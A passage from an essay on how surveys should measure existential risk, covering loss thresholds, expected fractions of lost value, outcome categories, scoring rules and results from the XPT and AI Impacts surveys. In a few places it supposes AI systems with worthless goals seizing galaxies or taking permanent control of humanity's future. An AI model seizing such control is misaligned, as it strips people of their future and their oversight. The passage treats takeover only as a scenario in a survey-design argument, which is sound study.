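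He also suggested reasons for the opposite view. For someone who believes that very few events would cause middling losses, leaving those events out of the definition would exclude little and make clear how bad the remaining ones are. The word "existential" also suggests a threat to humanity's existence, and so an outcome about as bad as extinction. Greaves uses extinction as her benchmark too. *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would.

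After looking again at Bostrom's four kinds, Bensinger accepted that Bostrom's meaning was close to Ord's, but he still thought his own was more useful. He considered a new term, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for losses of 5% or more. The other reader preferred to say "trajectory change" and state the size, since naming one range of losses would make people want names for the others.

Much of this dispute depends on whether people count what humanity loses or what it keeps. By the amount lost, a 40% loss belongs with a 90% loss, since it is a bit less than half as large as that and a hundred times as large as a 0.4% loss. But humanity keeps 60% of the value after a 40% loss, which is six times what it keeps after a 90% loss and more than half of what it keeps after a 0.4% loss, so by the amount kept, 40% belongs with 0.4%. Ord's phrase "very little remains" refers to what humanity keeps.

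The amount lost is the better guide for setting priorities. If two catastrophes are equally likely and equally easy to prevent, preventing a 40% loss does a hundred times as much good as preventing a 0.4% loss. Bensinger therefore has the stronger case about which outcomes deserve attention. But Ord's reading looks like a safer guide to what other people take the words to mean, and Bensinger expected that his respondents were somewhat closer to Ord's definition than to his own. If so, they were estimating the probability of a larger loss than he had in mind, so their estimates are too low for his purpose.

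### When the threshold changes the answer

The threshold probability, S(t), is the probability that the fractional loss L is at least t:

S(t) = P(L ≥ t)

It can never rise as t rises, because every future that loses at least 50% of the value also loses at least 10%. The drop between two thresholds is the probability of the losses that lie between them:

S(10%) − S(50%) = P(10% ≤ L < 50%)

If a respondent puts the probability of extinction at 0.2 and otherwise expects the future to go perfectly, then S(10%), S(50%) and S(90%) are all 0.2, so her answer is the same whichever of these thresholds defines a "drastic" loss.

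The threshold matters for Ruth, from the opening example. With her 10% chance of losing everything and 30% chance of losing 40%, S(10%) is 0.4 and S(50%) is 0.1. Her answer changes only at 40%, so she would answer 0.4 at thresholds of 10% and 35%, and 0.1 at 45% and 100%.

A threshold can also exaggerate a small disagreement. Suppose one respondent is certain that humanity will lose 49% of the future's value, and another is certain that it will lose 51%. With a threshold of 50%, the first gives a probability of 0 and the second a probability of 1. A third respondent, who is certain of extinction, also answers 1, although she expects a far worse future than the other two. Real respondents are less certain, so their answers would differ less, but a single threshold never shows how far above or below it they expect the loss to be.

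The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses two of the same cut-offs but measures the value achieved instead of the value lost. It calls a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. So a question with a 10% loss threshold in effect asks how likely humanity is to miss a near-best future, and one with a 50% threshold asks how likely it is to miss a mostly-great one. The essays caution that the 50% line has no special significance, since moving from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth just as much as moving from 45% to 55%.

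### Do failures lose almost everything?

Bensinger left "drastically" vague because he didn't want respondents to get stuck on the details when many AI disasters would be extreme enough to make the exact cutoff irrelevant. If a failure with advanced AI almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. He conceded that a number would have made it easier to calculate expected values.

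The vague wording is harmless only if failures are very bad and successes lose less value than the lowest threshold that any respondent might choose. If humanity avoids every disaster but still ends up with only 60% of the achievable value, someone who uses Bensinger's 10% threshold counts that as a catastrophe and someone who uses Ord's standard doesn't. Futures would have to cluster at both ends of the scale, as in the view that Forethought calls Dichotomy. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom similarly says that his concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

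Forethought considers three arguments for such clustering and finds none convincing. One, suggested by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilisation will gradually find its way to the best path, much as a planet captures an object that comes close enough. Forethought responds with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is valuable and not care, or he might deliberately avoid learning it in case it changed his mind.

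Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most decent civilisations would nearly reach. Many people have intuitions like this and wouldn't give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Forethought objects that badness has no matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures would vary hugely in value. That is a serious problem for Dichotomy but not for a threshold question, because losses of 150% and 5,000% both pass any threshold up to 100%.

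Forethought's other objection to an upper limit on value matters more here. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and alien civilisations already contribute a great deal, then humanity adds only a small amount to a very large total. A curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range, so the value humanity adds would grow roughly in proportion to the resources it uses well. If humanity used only half of its resources well, it would lose about half of the value it could have achieved.

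The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be a thousand or more times as good as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation achieves almost none of the possible value unless it finds and pursues that use. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups may settle different parts of space. If some of them use their share in the best way and others don't, the total value can fall anywhere between the extremes. AI failures can also cause partial losses. If AI systems with worthless goals take 40% of the reachable galaxies and people make the best possible use of the rest, about 40% of the value is lost, far less than 98%.

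MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a civilisation could lose a great deal without any such disaster. A rich and peaceful society might treat conscious digital beings as property, or let whoever reaches a star system first keep it. It might fill the future with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships, which would be ideal if only pleasure matters but a terrible waste if other things matter too. The people living in these societies might not see them as failures. In one of the essays' examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the future's value is only about 0.02 if it is the product of the factors.

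We can use their toy model with five random factors to calculate S(t) for someone who thinks this way. The calculation treats the 99.9th percentile of surviving futures as the best feasible future and adds a 20% chance of a near-total loss, in line with MacAskill's illustrative figures. The table compares the result with Ruth's answers and those of the all-or-nothing respondent.

| What the respondent expects | S(1%) | S(10%) | S(50%) | S(90%) | S(99%) |
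|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of total loss, otherwise none | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ruth: 10% chance of total loss, 30% chance of losing 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Toy model of survival, plus a 20% chance of near-total loss | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The respondent in the last row doesn't believe in Dichotomy, but her answer barely changes between thresholds of 10% and 50%, because the loss exceeds both in nearly every future she expects. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80%, as in Bensinger's example, lowers her answer only from 0.99 to 0.93. Raising it from 90% to 99%, a choice nobody in the 2021 discussion argued about, lowers her answer from 0.85 to 0.51. The exact figures depend on a crude model, but they show that answers can be most sensitive to thresholds well above those people usually discuss.

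*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the essays, objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't produce a future of negative value, though such futures are easy to imagine. Including them would raise the expected loss, perhaps by a lot, but would affect S(t) less, since most futures in the model already lose over 90%. The reply also notes that with hundreds of factors, the future might on average fall short of a near-best one by a factor of about 10^20, which would make the threshold unimportant again. With 200 factors in the toy model, more than 99% of surviving futures lose over 99% of the best feasible future's value, so the respondent should answer close to 1 at all five thresholds.

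A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker form of Dichotomy about "lock-ins", choices of values or institutions that become effectively permanent. The commenter finds it plausible that most lock-ins leading humanity away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, middling losses are uncommon, and Ord's and Bensinger's thresholds give similar answers. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. The commenter's view is an intuition rather than an argument, but it's probably close to what Bensinger had in mind.

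Another commenter thinks that dividing up space could support clustering, because good and bad results would average out across a vast number of independent groups. All futures in which humanity survives long enough to spread would then have about the same total value. But that total could be anywhere on the scale, so the choice of threshold could still matter a great deal. If the total were 30% of the best feasible value, each of these futures would lose 70%. A respondent who also put the risk of extinction at 0.2 would then have to answer 1 at a threshold of 50% and 0.2 at a threshold of 90%.

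Bensinger's defence works better for his own questions than for a general question about existential risk. His question about intentions doesn't cover a society that uses obedient AI to build a mediocre future, however much value that society wastes. Even so, the exact meaning of "drastically less" mattered to one respondent, who chose a number between the answers for two readings of the phrase.

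### Asking at several thresholds

Respondents may hold any of these views, so a designer can ask for S(t) at more than one t. In the 2021 discussion, a commenter proposed using some of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. The commenter could imagine most safety researchers giving nearly identical answers to all of them, but could also imagine large differences, and thought it worth finding out. The commenter also thought it was probably impossible to use all five at once, because one answer would prime the next.

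Priming could distort answers in two ways. A respondent who has just given a probability of 0.1 for a loss of at least 90% may adjust that number slightly for a loss of at least 10%, instead of thinking again. Her answers would then understate how likely she thinks losses between 10% and 90% are. Or she may infer from a column of thresholds that the researcher expects her numbers to differ, and spread them out even though she expects either almost no loss or an almost total one. Her answers would then overstate the probability of losses in between.

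The evidence for this worry is indirect. Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) concludes from a set of studies that laypeople's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, and can shift with small changes of framing. It suggests this is partly because the questions are hard and partly because most people haven't thought much about them. Experts have thought much more about extinction than laypeople, and the studies were about how bad an outcome is rather than how likely it is. But few experts can have a settled view on the probability of losing between 10% and 50% of the future's value, so experts may also take hints from the question's wording.

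A designer can avoid priming entirely by randomly assigning each respondent to a single threshold, but this takes a large sample. Dividing Bensinger's 44 respondents among five thresholds would have left about nine people in each group. Individual answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.98, so the group medians would have varied a lot by chance. The design also hides how each person spreads probability across different sizes of loss. If the group asked about a 10% loss has a median of 0.4 and the group asked about a 90% loss has a median of 0.1, the designer can't tell whether most people expect middling losses or the groups contain different people.

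Putting the thresholds on one page makes priming more likely, but it also helps respondents to be consistent. Someone who answers 0.2 for a loss of at least 10% and 0.3 for a loss of at least 90% has contradicted herself. She may have taken "at least 10%" to mean "about 10%", and she's more likely to notice the mistake if she can see both questions. Showing the higher threshold first to half of the respondents, chosen at random, would reveal whether the order affects the answers.

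Two thresholds seem right for most surveys, and 10% and 90% are a good pair. They correspond roughly to the positions of Bensinger and Ord, and they divide the scale into small, middling and near-total losses. The difference between a respondent's two answers is her probability of a middling loss. A third threshold at 50% would show how she splits that probability between losses above and below half, but most respondents would have to invent the extra number. The 1% threshold adds little, because almost any realistic future falls at least 1% short of the best feasible one. The 99% threshold is worth including only if the survey measures losses against the best feasible future and respondents may agree with MacAskill that survival alone secures little of that future's value.

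### Which thresholds suit which purpose

A survey that continues an older series has to stay comparable with questions that never stated a threshold. Clarke and colleagues, for example, used Bostrom's definition and included cases in which humanity survives but falls "permanently and drastically short" of its full potential. If there is room for only one threshold, 90% is the best guess at what most earlier respondents meant, although some surely meant less. It is better to give a random half of the sample the old wording and the other half the 10% and 90% thresholds. If answers to the old wording are close to those at 90%, people have probably been reading "drastic" as Ord does. If the answers at 10% and 90% are nearly the same, the experiment can't show which reading people used, but the reading also makes little difference to the older results.

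Any single threshold can mislead people who are setting priorities. Forethought gives an example in which advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in authoritarian control that permanently lowers the value of civilisation by 5%. If a catastrophe is defined as losing at least 10% of the future's value, the government reduces the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 0 and looks like a clear improvement, even though it loses 5% of that value to avoid an expected loss of 1%. If the threshold is 1%, the government raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 100%, which greatly exaggerates the harm.

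Forethought would rather have people work on "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. By this standard, a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of losing a tenth of the future's value are equally large. A funder needs to know both the size and the probability of each loss to compare them, so a survey meant to guide spending should use at least the 10% and 90% thresholds, or ask directly for the expected fraction of value lost.

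The survey should also ask about extinction separately. In the last row of the table, the answer of 0.85 at the 90% threshold combines a 0.2 chance of near-total loss with a 0.65 chance that humanity survives but wastes most of its opportunities. MacAskill calculates that if surviving futures average 10% of the best feasible value, eliminating a 20% risk of near-total loss would gain 2% of that value. Raising surviving futures to the best feasible level would gain 72%, although he thinks this may be much harder. A funder who saw only the 0.85 wouldn't know which of the two problems the experts were worried about.

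To map disagreement, the designer needs enough thresholds to show the shape of each respondent's beliefs, usually losses of 10%, 50% and 90%. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) matches different distributions of future value to different priorities, and draws them on a scale that covers many orders of magnitude as well as negative values. On such a scale, futures worth 10% and 0.1% of the best feasible one are far apart, whereas futures worth 50% and 90% are close together. If respondents think about value this way, loss thresholds of 90%, 99% and 99.9% will separate them better than the usual ones. The designer can find out by asking a few respondents in a pilot what share of the best feasible value they would expect a surviving civilisation to achieve.

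## Choose between a probability, an expected fraction and a set of outcomes

In a threshold question, respondents estimate how likely the loss is to reach a certain size. Zhang also suggested asking what fraction of the future's value respondents expect humanity to lose. A designer can also describe several kinds of future and ask for the probability of each. The choice matters because an answer in one form is often compatible with very different answers in the others.

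### From threshold probabilities to an expected loss

As long as L stays between 0 and 1, the expected fractional loss is the area under the curve of S(t):

E[L] = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt

Ruth's beliefs show why. Her 30% chance of losing 40% counts towards S(t) at every threshold up to 40% but none above, so it adds a strip 0.3 high and 0.4 wide to a graph of S(t). The strip's area, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, is also the amount this outcome adds to her average loss. Her 10% chance of extinction adds a strip 0.1 high and 1 wide, which brings both the total area and her average loss to 0.22.

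A single threshold answer gives only one point on the curve. Suppose a respondent puts the probability of losing at least 90% at 0.2. Her expected loss is smallest if those futures lose exactly 90% and all the others lose nothing, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It is largest if those futures lose everything and all the others fall just short of the threshold, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The same reasoning works for any threshold:

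t·S(t) ≤ E[L] ≤ t + (1 − t)·S(t)

A funder who reads her 0.2 as an expected loss of 20% could therefore underestimate her expected loss by a factor of more than four. Some answers are more informative. If she also answers 0.2 at a threshold of 10%, her expected loss can't exceed 28%, because she gives an 80% chance to losses below 10%. Someone who answers 0.8 at a threshold of 90% must expect a loss of at least 72%.

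Answers at 10%, 50% and 90% together give a narrower range:

0.1·S(10%) + 0.4·S(50%) + 0.4·S(90%) ≤ E[L] ≤ 0.1 + 0.4·S(10%) + 0.4·S(50%) + 0.1·S(90%)

If a respondent gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to losing at least 10%, 50% and 90% of future value, her expected loss is between 0.25 and 0.44 of that value. Without the 50% answer, the range would be 0.21 to 0.52. With all three answers, the width of the range is 0.1 + 0.3 × (S(10%) − S(90%)), where S(x) is the probability she gives to losing at least x. The range is therefore narrowest for people who think losses between 10% and 90% are unlikely. For example, someone who answers 0.2 all three times has an expected loss between 0.18 and 0.28.

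Two more invented respondents, Anna and Karim, have the same expected loss as Ruth but very different beliefs.

| | Beliefs | E[L] | S(10%) | S(50%) | S(90%) | Range for E[L] from the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 22% chance of losing everything, otherwise no loss | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Ruth | 10% chance of losing everything, 30% chance of losing 40% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
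| Karim | Certain loss of 22% | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

Karim seems more than four times as worried as Anna at the 10% threshold, but not worried at all at 50% or 90%. A single threshold doesn't show the sizes of the losses, so changing it can reverse the order of the respondents.

An expected fraction also hides whether people expect a total or a partial loss. Suppose Anna thinks humanity has a 22% chance of losing all its future value and will otherwise lose none. Karim is sure that humanity won't lose everything, but he expects it to lose 22% of that value. She would presumably want to spend money on preventing a disaster, and he would want to spend it on improving a future he considers safe. A survey that reported 0.22 for both would correctly describe their expected losses but wouldn't help anyone choose between their policies.

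Some experts already think in expected fractions. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview (Filan 2021) that he drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Filan had to ask whether this was the loss if alignment definitely failed, or the overall loss given that it might not fail. Christiano meant the overall loss. If humanity failed at alignment as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. The two readings differ by a factor of five to ten, and an attentive interviewer who knew the subject couldn't tell which he meant. A written question has to settle this in advance, for example by adding "taking into account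 the chance that it does not happen".

### Can people report an average?

To give an expected fraction, a respondent has to imagine many possible futures, judge the loss in each one and average the losses, weighted by probability. No survey in this field has shown that people can do this reliably, but economists have studied a similar task for decades. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for single predictions of growth and inflation and for the probabilities that each will fall within various ranges, so researchers can check whether the two kinds of answer agree.

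Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that most single predictions were close to the centre of the same person's probability distribution. When the two differed, the single prediction tended to give a more favourable view of the economy. They concluded that agencies should ask for probabilities instead of single predictions.

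Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, defends single predictions, which his earlier work had found more accurate than averages calculated from the same forecasters' distributions. He used surveys from 1968 to 2010 to check whether forecasters, when revising both kinds of answer, gave more weight to new information as the target date approached. They should, because the economy then has less time to return to its usual path. A model of such learning explained the single predictions fairly well but not the averages. Clements suggests that forecasters may be better at expressing their best guess as one number, or have more incentive to do so, and that researchers may also distort the distributions when they convert them into averages. Either way, he sees a case for asking forecasters for both a single prediction and a distribution.

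This is mildly encouraging for the expected fraction, but the comparison makes it look better than it should. A typical distribution for next year's inflation has one hump, so its mean (the probability-weighted average), median (the value with equal chances on either side) and most likely value are close together. A forecaster can report any of them and be roughly right. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, a 2009 paper on how to judge such predictions, quotes a warning that users sometimes assume forecasters are reporting means when nobody asked for means, and that some forecasters may report medians or most likely values instead.

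For existential risk, these numbers can be very different. Anna and Ruth each have a mean loss of 0.22, but their median and most likely losses are 0. If a survey asks "What fraction of the future's value do you expect humanity to lose?", both could reasonably answer "none", because in ordinary English, to "expect" something is to think it will probably happen. Karim would answer 22%, so he would appear to be the only pessimist.

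The question should therefore describe the average without relying on the word "expect". It could ask respondents to imagine 100 equally likely futures, add up the fractional losses and divide by 100. Anna would imagine 22 futures that lose everything and 78 that lose nothing. This is only a suggestion, and it would need a pilot to check whether people really do the sum. Alternatively, the survey could ask how likely different levels of loss are, and the researcher could calculate the average.

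Economists have found that professionals will give quite detailed distributions. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) describes the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of about 60 forecasters, who on average spread their probability over nearly six ranges. The paper also notes that the average calculated from such answers depends partly on the conventions used. With thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%, for example, a researcher has to assume where the losses between 10% and 50% lie. For Karim, the bounds above show that such an assumption can move the calculated average anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

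The choice of ranges can also influence respondents. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, tested an alternative without preset ranges. Participants made several predictions of the same quantity, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. If the penalty for guessing one unit too low is nine times the penalty for guessing one unit too high, the best prediction is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Changing the penalties reveals other points of the distribution, and participants never have to state a probability.

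In their laboratory experiment, participants made these predictions faster than they assigned the usual probabilities to preset ranges, and they found predicting more convenient. Distributions were too narrow with the preset ranges but not with the predictions. However, the predictions were more biased on some tasks, and participants who knew little about a quantity were more accurate with the ranges. Eyting and Schmidt think these participants took the ranges as a hint. Such hints are less desirable in a survey about the long-term future, because the designer has no better information than the respondents.

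Their method is also a poor fit for beliefs like Anna's. Suppose a survey asks for the losses that humanity has a 50%, 25% and 5% chance of reaching or exceeding. Anna has to answer 0%, 0% and 100%. She would give the same three answers whether she put the chance of total loss at 6% or 24%, a difference that most readers of the survey would care about a great deal. When beliefs are concentrated at the ends of the scale, it is better to fix the size of the loss and ask for its probability.

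In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) also report evidence for asking for distributions. They used data from 530 experts on 580 quantities from their own fields, and the median of the experts' combined distributions predicted those quantities well. As with inflation, researchers could compare the predictions with the true values. Nobody can do that for the share of the future's value that humanity will lose, so this kind of evidence can show which format people find manageable, but not which gives the more accurate estimate of existential risk.

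### Futures worse than extinction

If some futures are worse than extinction, the area under S(t) continues past a threshold of 100%, so answers at lower thresholds can't put an upper limit on E[L]. An answer of 0.2 at the 90% threshold implies an expected loss of at least 0.18 (provided that no future is better than the comparison world), but the expected loss could be 0.5, 2 or 200.

Her answer to an expected-fraction question would depend on how many times worse than extinction she thinks the worst futures are, and few people have a settled opinion about that. Some people do take such futures seriously. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which humanity survives, one participant wrote that the expected value of the future could be "really bad" if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

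Economic surveys have a similar problem with their outermost ranges, which are open-ended. For inflation, Clements replaces "less than −2%" with a range from −3% to −2.1%. This has little effect on the average when forecasters put almost no probability there. But a respondent might give "worse than extinction" a probability of 0.05. Those futures would then add 0.055 to her expected loss if the researcher treated them as a loss of 110%, and 0.5 if the researcher treated them as a loss of 1,000%.

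The practical solution is to count any future worse than extinction as a loss of 100% in the main question and ask separately how likely such a future is. The main answer is then the area under the curve up to 100%, so the bounds hold again. This answer understates the concern of people who worry mostly about futures full of suffering, but readers can identify those people from the probabilities they give in the separate question.

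### Why money can't reward accurate answers

Economists often pay participants for accurate beliefs. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) reviews methods that offer people risky choices designed so that they do best by answering honestly. One of these methods, the quadratic scoring rule, awards points for a stated probability once the outcome is known. In the version that Eyting and Schmidt use, a person who gives an event a probability of 0.2 scores 0.72 if it happens and 1.92 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.2, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 1.92 = 1.68. Stating 0.1 or 0.3 instead would reduce it to 1.66.

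This fails for extinction, because she can collect her winnings only if humanity survives. Only her score for survival matters, and that is 1.92 if she states 0.2, 1.98 if she states 0.1 and 2 if she states 0, so she does best by stating 0 whatever she believes.

Existential catastrophes other than extinction leave survivors who could reward accurate forecasts, but nobody can confirm, for example, that a dictatorship is permanent until long after the respondents are dead. Accurate estimates of an expected fraction are harder still to reward, because even a judge who could watch the whole future would have to decide how valuable it was, and the respondents may not accept the judge's values.

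The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, between June and October 2022. To avoid a long wait before scoring forecasts for dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", as Hadshar explains in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher if they predicted the others well.

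Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may or may not go with knowledge of the future. The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among the top-scoring fifth of experts, a group of only five, was 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar allows that this could be because they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for 2100. Payment may still persuade people to take part and think carefully, and a survey can offer it for that reason without claiming that it makes answers accurate.

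### Describe the outcomes and ask for their probabilities

A designer who doesn't want to ask for fractions of value can name several kinds of outcome and let respondents divide 100% among them. AI Impacts did this in its surveys of machine-learning researchers. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform people at every task, will exist at some point, and asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run". The five classes ranged from "extremely good" (for example, a surge in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, extinction).

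*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) gives the averages for the 2022 survey. To turn them into an expected loss, a reader has to decide how much value humanity loses in each class. The table shows two possible choices, neither from the survey.

| Class | Average probability in 2022 | Loss, mild assumption | Loss, severe assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 0% | 0% |
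| On balance good | 26% | 10% | 50% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 50% | 90% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 90% | 99% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected loss | | 0.41 | 0.61 |

(The averages add up to 99% because of rounding, so the calculation divides by 0.99.)

More than half of the difference between 0.41 and 0.61 comes from the "on balance good" class. The "on balance bad" class contributes little because its loss is close to total under either assumption. So the least certain part of the calculation is how much value a fairly good future would miss. If even an "extremely good" future achieved only half of the best feasible value, the severe assumption would give 0.73. All three figures use the same probabilities from respondents.

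The class names also suggest a comparison with how things would go without the technology, since that is the most natural reading of an "impact on humanity". A "more or less neutral" impact would then leave humanity about as well off as it would have been otherwise, which might be a loss of 20% or 99.99% compared with the best feasible future. The classes show whether researchers expect AI to do good or harm, which is what the question asked, but they don't measure lost potential.

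They do show how opinion is distributed. The median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5%, but the average was 14% because some people gave much higher numbers. The share who put it at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Averages are the right figures for calculating expected loss, because the group's average probabilities give the average of its members' expected losses. Medians don't have this property, and the medians for the five classes may not even add up to 100%.

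Grace thinks many respondents had disasters on the scale of human extinction in mind for the worst class, "extremely bad", because separate questions about extinction and similarly severe disempowerment gave comparable medians. That is plausible, but "extremely bad" could also cover a terrible century from which humanity recovers.

The XPT avoided such doubts by counting people. It defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the first definition is so strict that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet it. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. The definition of extinction is loose, since it would include a fall to 4,000 people even if their descendants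 rebuilt civilisation.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% probability of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% probability of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Two people who disagree about these numbers can be fairly sure that they disagree about the world. The questions also need their end date because, as Greaves notes, humanity is bound to die out eventually.

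But counting people misses permanently bad futures in which most people survive. A global dictatorship that takes power without mass killing and lasts for a million years is neither a catastrophe nor an extinction by the XPT's definitions. One argument that XPT teams gave for a low risk of extinction from AI was that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Another was that AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Both are reasons to think that people would survive, but not that humanity would keep control of its future. An AI system that took the rest of the universe could leave everyone alive and still destroy nearly all the value humanity might have created.

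The definitions also make it hard to compare the XPT with other estimates. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120, while the median XPT superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader and his period longer. Ord and the superforecasters surely disagree about AI as well, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

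### Combine the probabilities with the losses

Described outcomes are easier to judge than fractions of value, and a designer can get both by asking how much value humanity would lose, on average, if each outcome occurred. If the outcomes A₁, A₂ and so on don't overlap and cover every possibility, then

E[L] = P(A₁) × E[L | A₁] + P(A₂) × E[L | A₂] + …

where E[L | A₁] is the expected loss given that the future is of kind A₁.

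The XPT's medians show what this adds. An extinction will normally also be a catastrophe, so we can subtract the median probability of extinction from that of catastrophe. This gives the experts a 14% chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction and an 80% chance of neither, compared with 8% and 91% for superforecasters. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believes. The XPT didn't ask about losses, so the losses below are invented.

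| Assumed loss after a catastrophe short of extinction | Assumed loss if neither happens by 2100 | Experts' E[L] | Superforecasters' E[L] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.29 |

In the first row, the experts expect a loss almost five times as large as the superforecasters do (0.067 against 0.014 before rounding). In the last row, the two groups almost agree, because most of the expected loss comes from futures in which neither disaster happens by 2100. The tournament collected no information about how good those futures would be. A reader who took its extinction forecasts as estimates of existential risk would have to assume those futures would be close to perfect.

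A better set of outcomes would separate the ways humanity can survive and still lose most of its potential. Here is how an invented respondent might answer.

| Outcome | Probability | Average loss if it happens | Contribution to E[L] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early | 5% | 100% | 0.050 |
| AI systems take permanent control and people survive | 10% | 95% | 0.095 |
| A group of people establishes a permanent dictatorship | 10% | 60% | 0.060 |
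| None of these | 75% | 20% | 0.150 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.355 |

An extinction question would have collected only her 5%. The full table shows that she thinks permanent AI control is a bigger problem than extinction, and that the largest part of her expected loss comes from futures without any of the named disasters. If another respondent has the same total but different numbers in the rows, the two can see which rows they disagree about.

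The outcomes must not overlap, or the total will count some losses twice. If AI systems take control and later kill everyone, the respondent needs to know whether this belongs in the first row or the second. The simplest rule is to classify each future by the first outcome on the list that applies. The list also needs a "none of these" row. Without one, respondents have to put a mediocre but free society in a category that doesn't fit, and the probabilities leave out any outcome the designer didn't think of.

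It is riskier to add up losses cause by cause without dividing the futures into separate outcomes. Christiano said in the interview that humanity can't take many 20% losses before it has no potential left. If each loss removes 20% of what remains, three leave 51% and ten leave 11%. Simple addition would put the total loss after ten at 200%, which would mean an outcome far worse than extinction.

The average losses in the table also don't determine S(t). The respondent may think that every permanent dictatorship would lose about 60% of the value, or that half would lose 20% and the other half would lose all of it. Her average is 60% either way, but permanent dictatorships add 0.10 to her probability of losing at least half of the value in the first case and only 0.05 in the second. A designer who needs a threshold probability has to ask for it directly.

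An outcome's contribution to E[L] also doesn't show how much good preventing it would do. Dictatorships, for example, may tend to arise in worlds that were already badly run, so some of the loss might have happened anyway. A survey meant to inform decisions about prevention has to ask how much of the loss the outcome itself would cause.

Asking for a probability and a loss for each of four outcomes requires eight numbers, which is a lot to ask of an expert. If the survey has space for them, the software can calculate the total, show it to the respondent and invite her to change either the total or her entries. A respondent who gives an overall estimate of 10% and then sees a calculated total of 35.5% has given inconsistent answers, and she can judge better than the researcher which number is wrong.

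## What changes of wording have done to experts' answers

Even after a designer has chosen a comparison, a threshold and a form of answer, two wordings that should get the same number often get different ones. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assign respondents to different wordings. The groups' beliefs then differ only by chance, so a gap between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. Separate surveys that use different wordings usually also have different respondents, dates and organisers, so a gap between their answers could come from any of these differences.

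### Three questions about extinction

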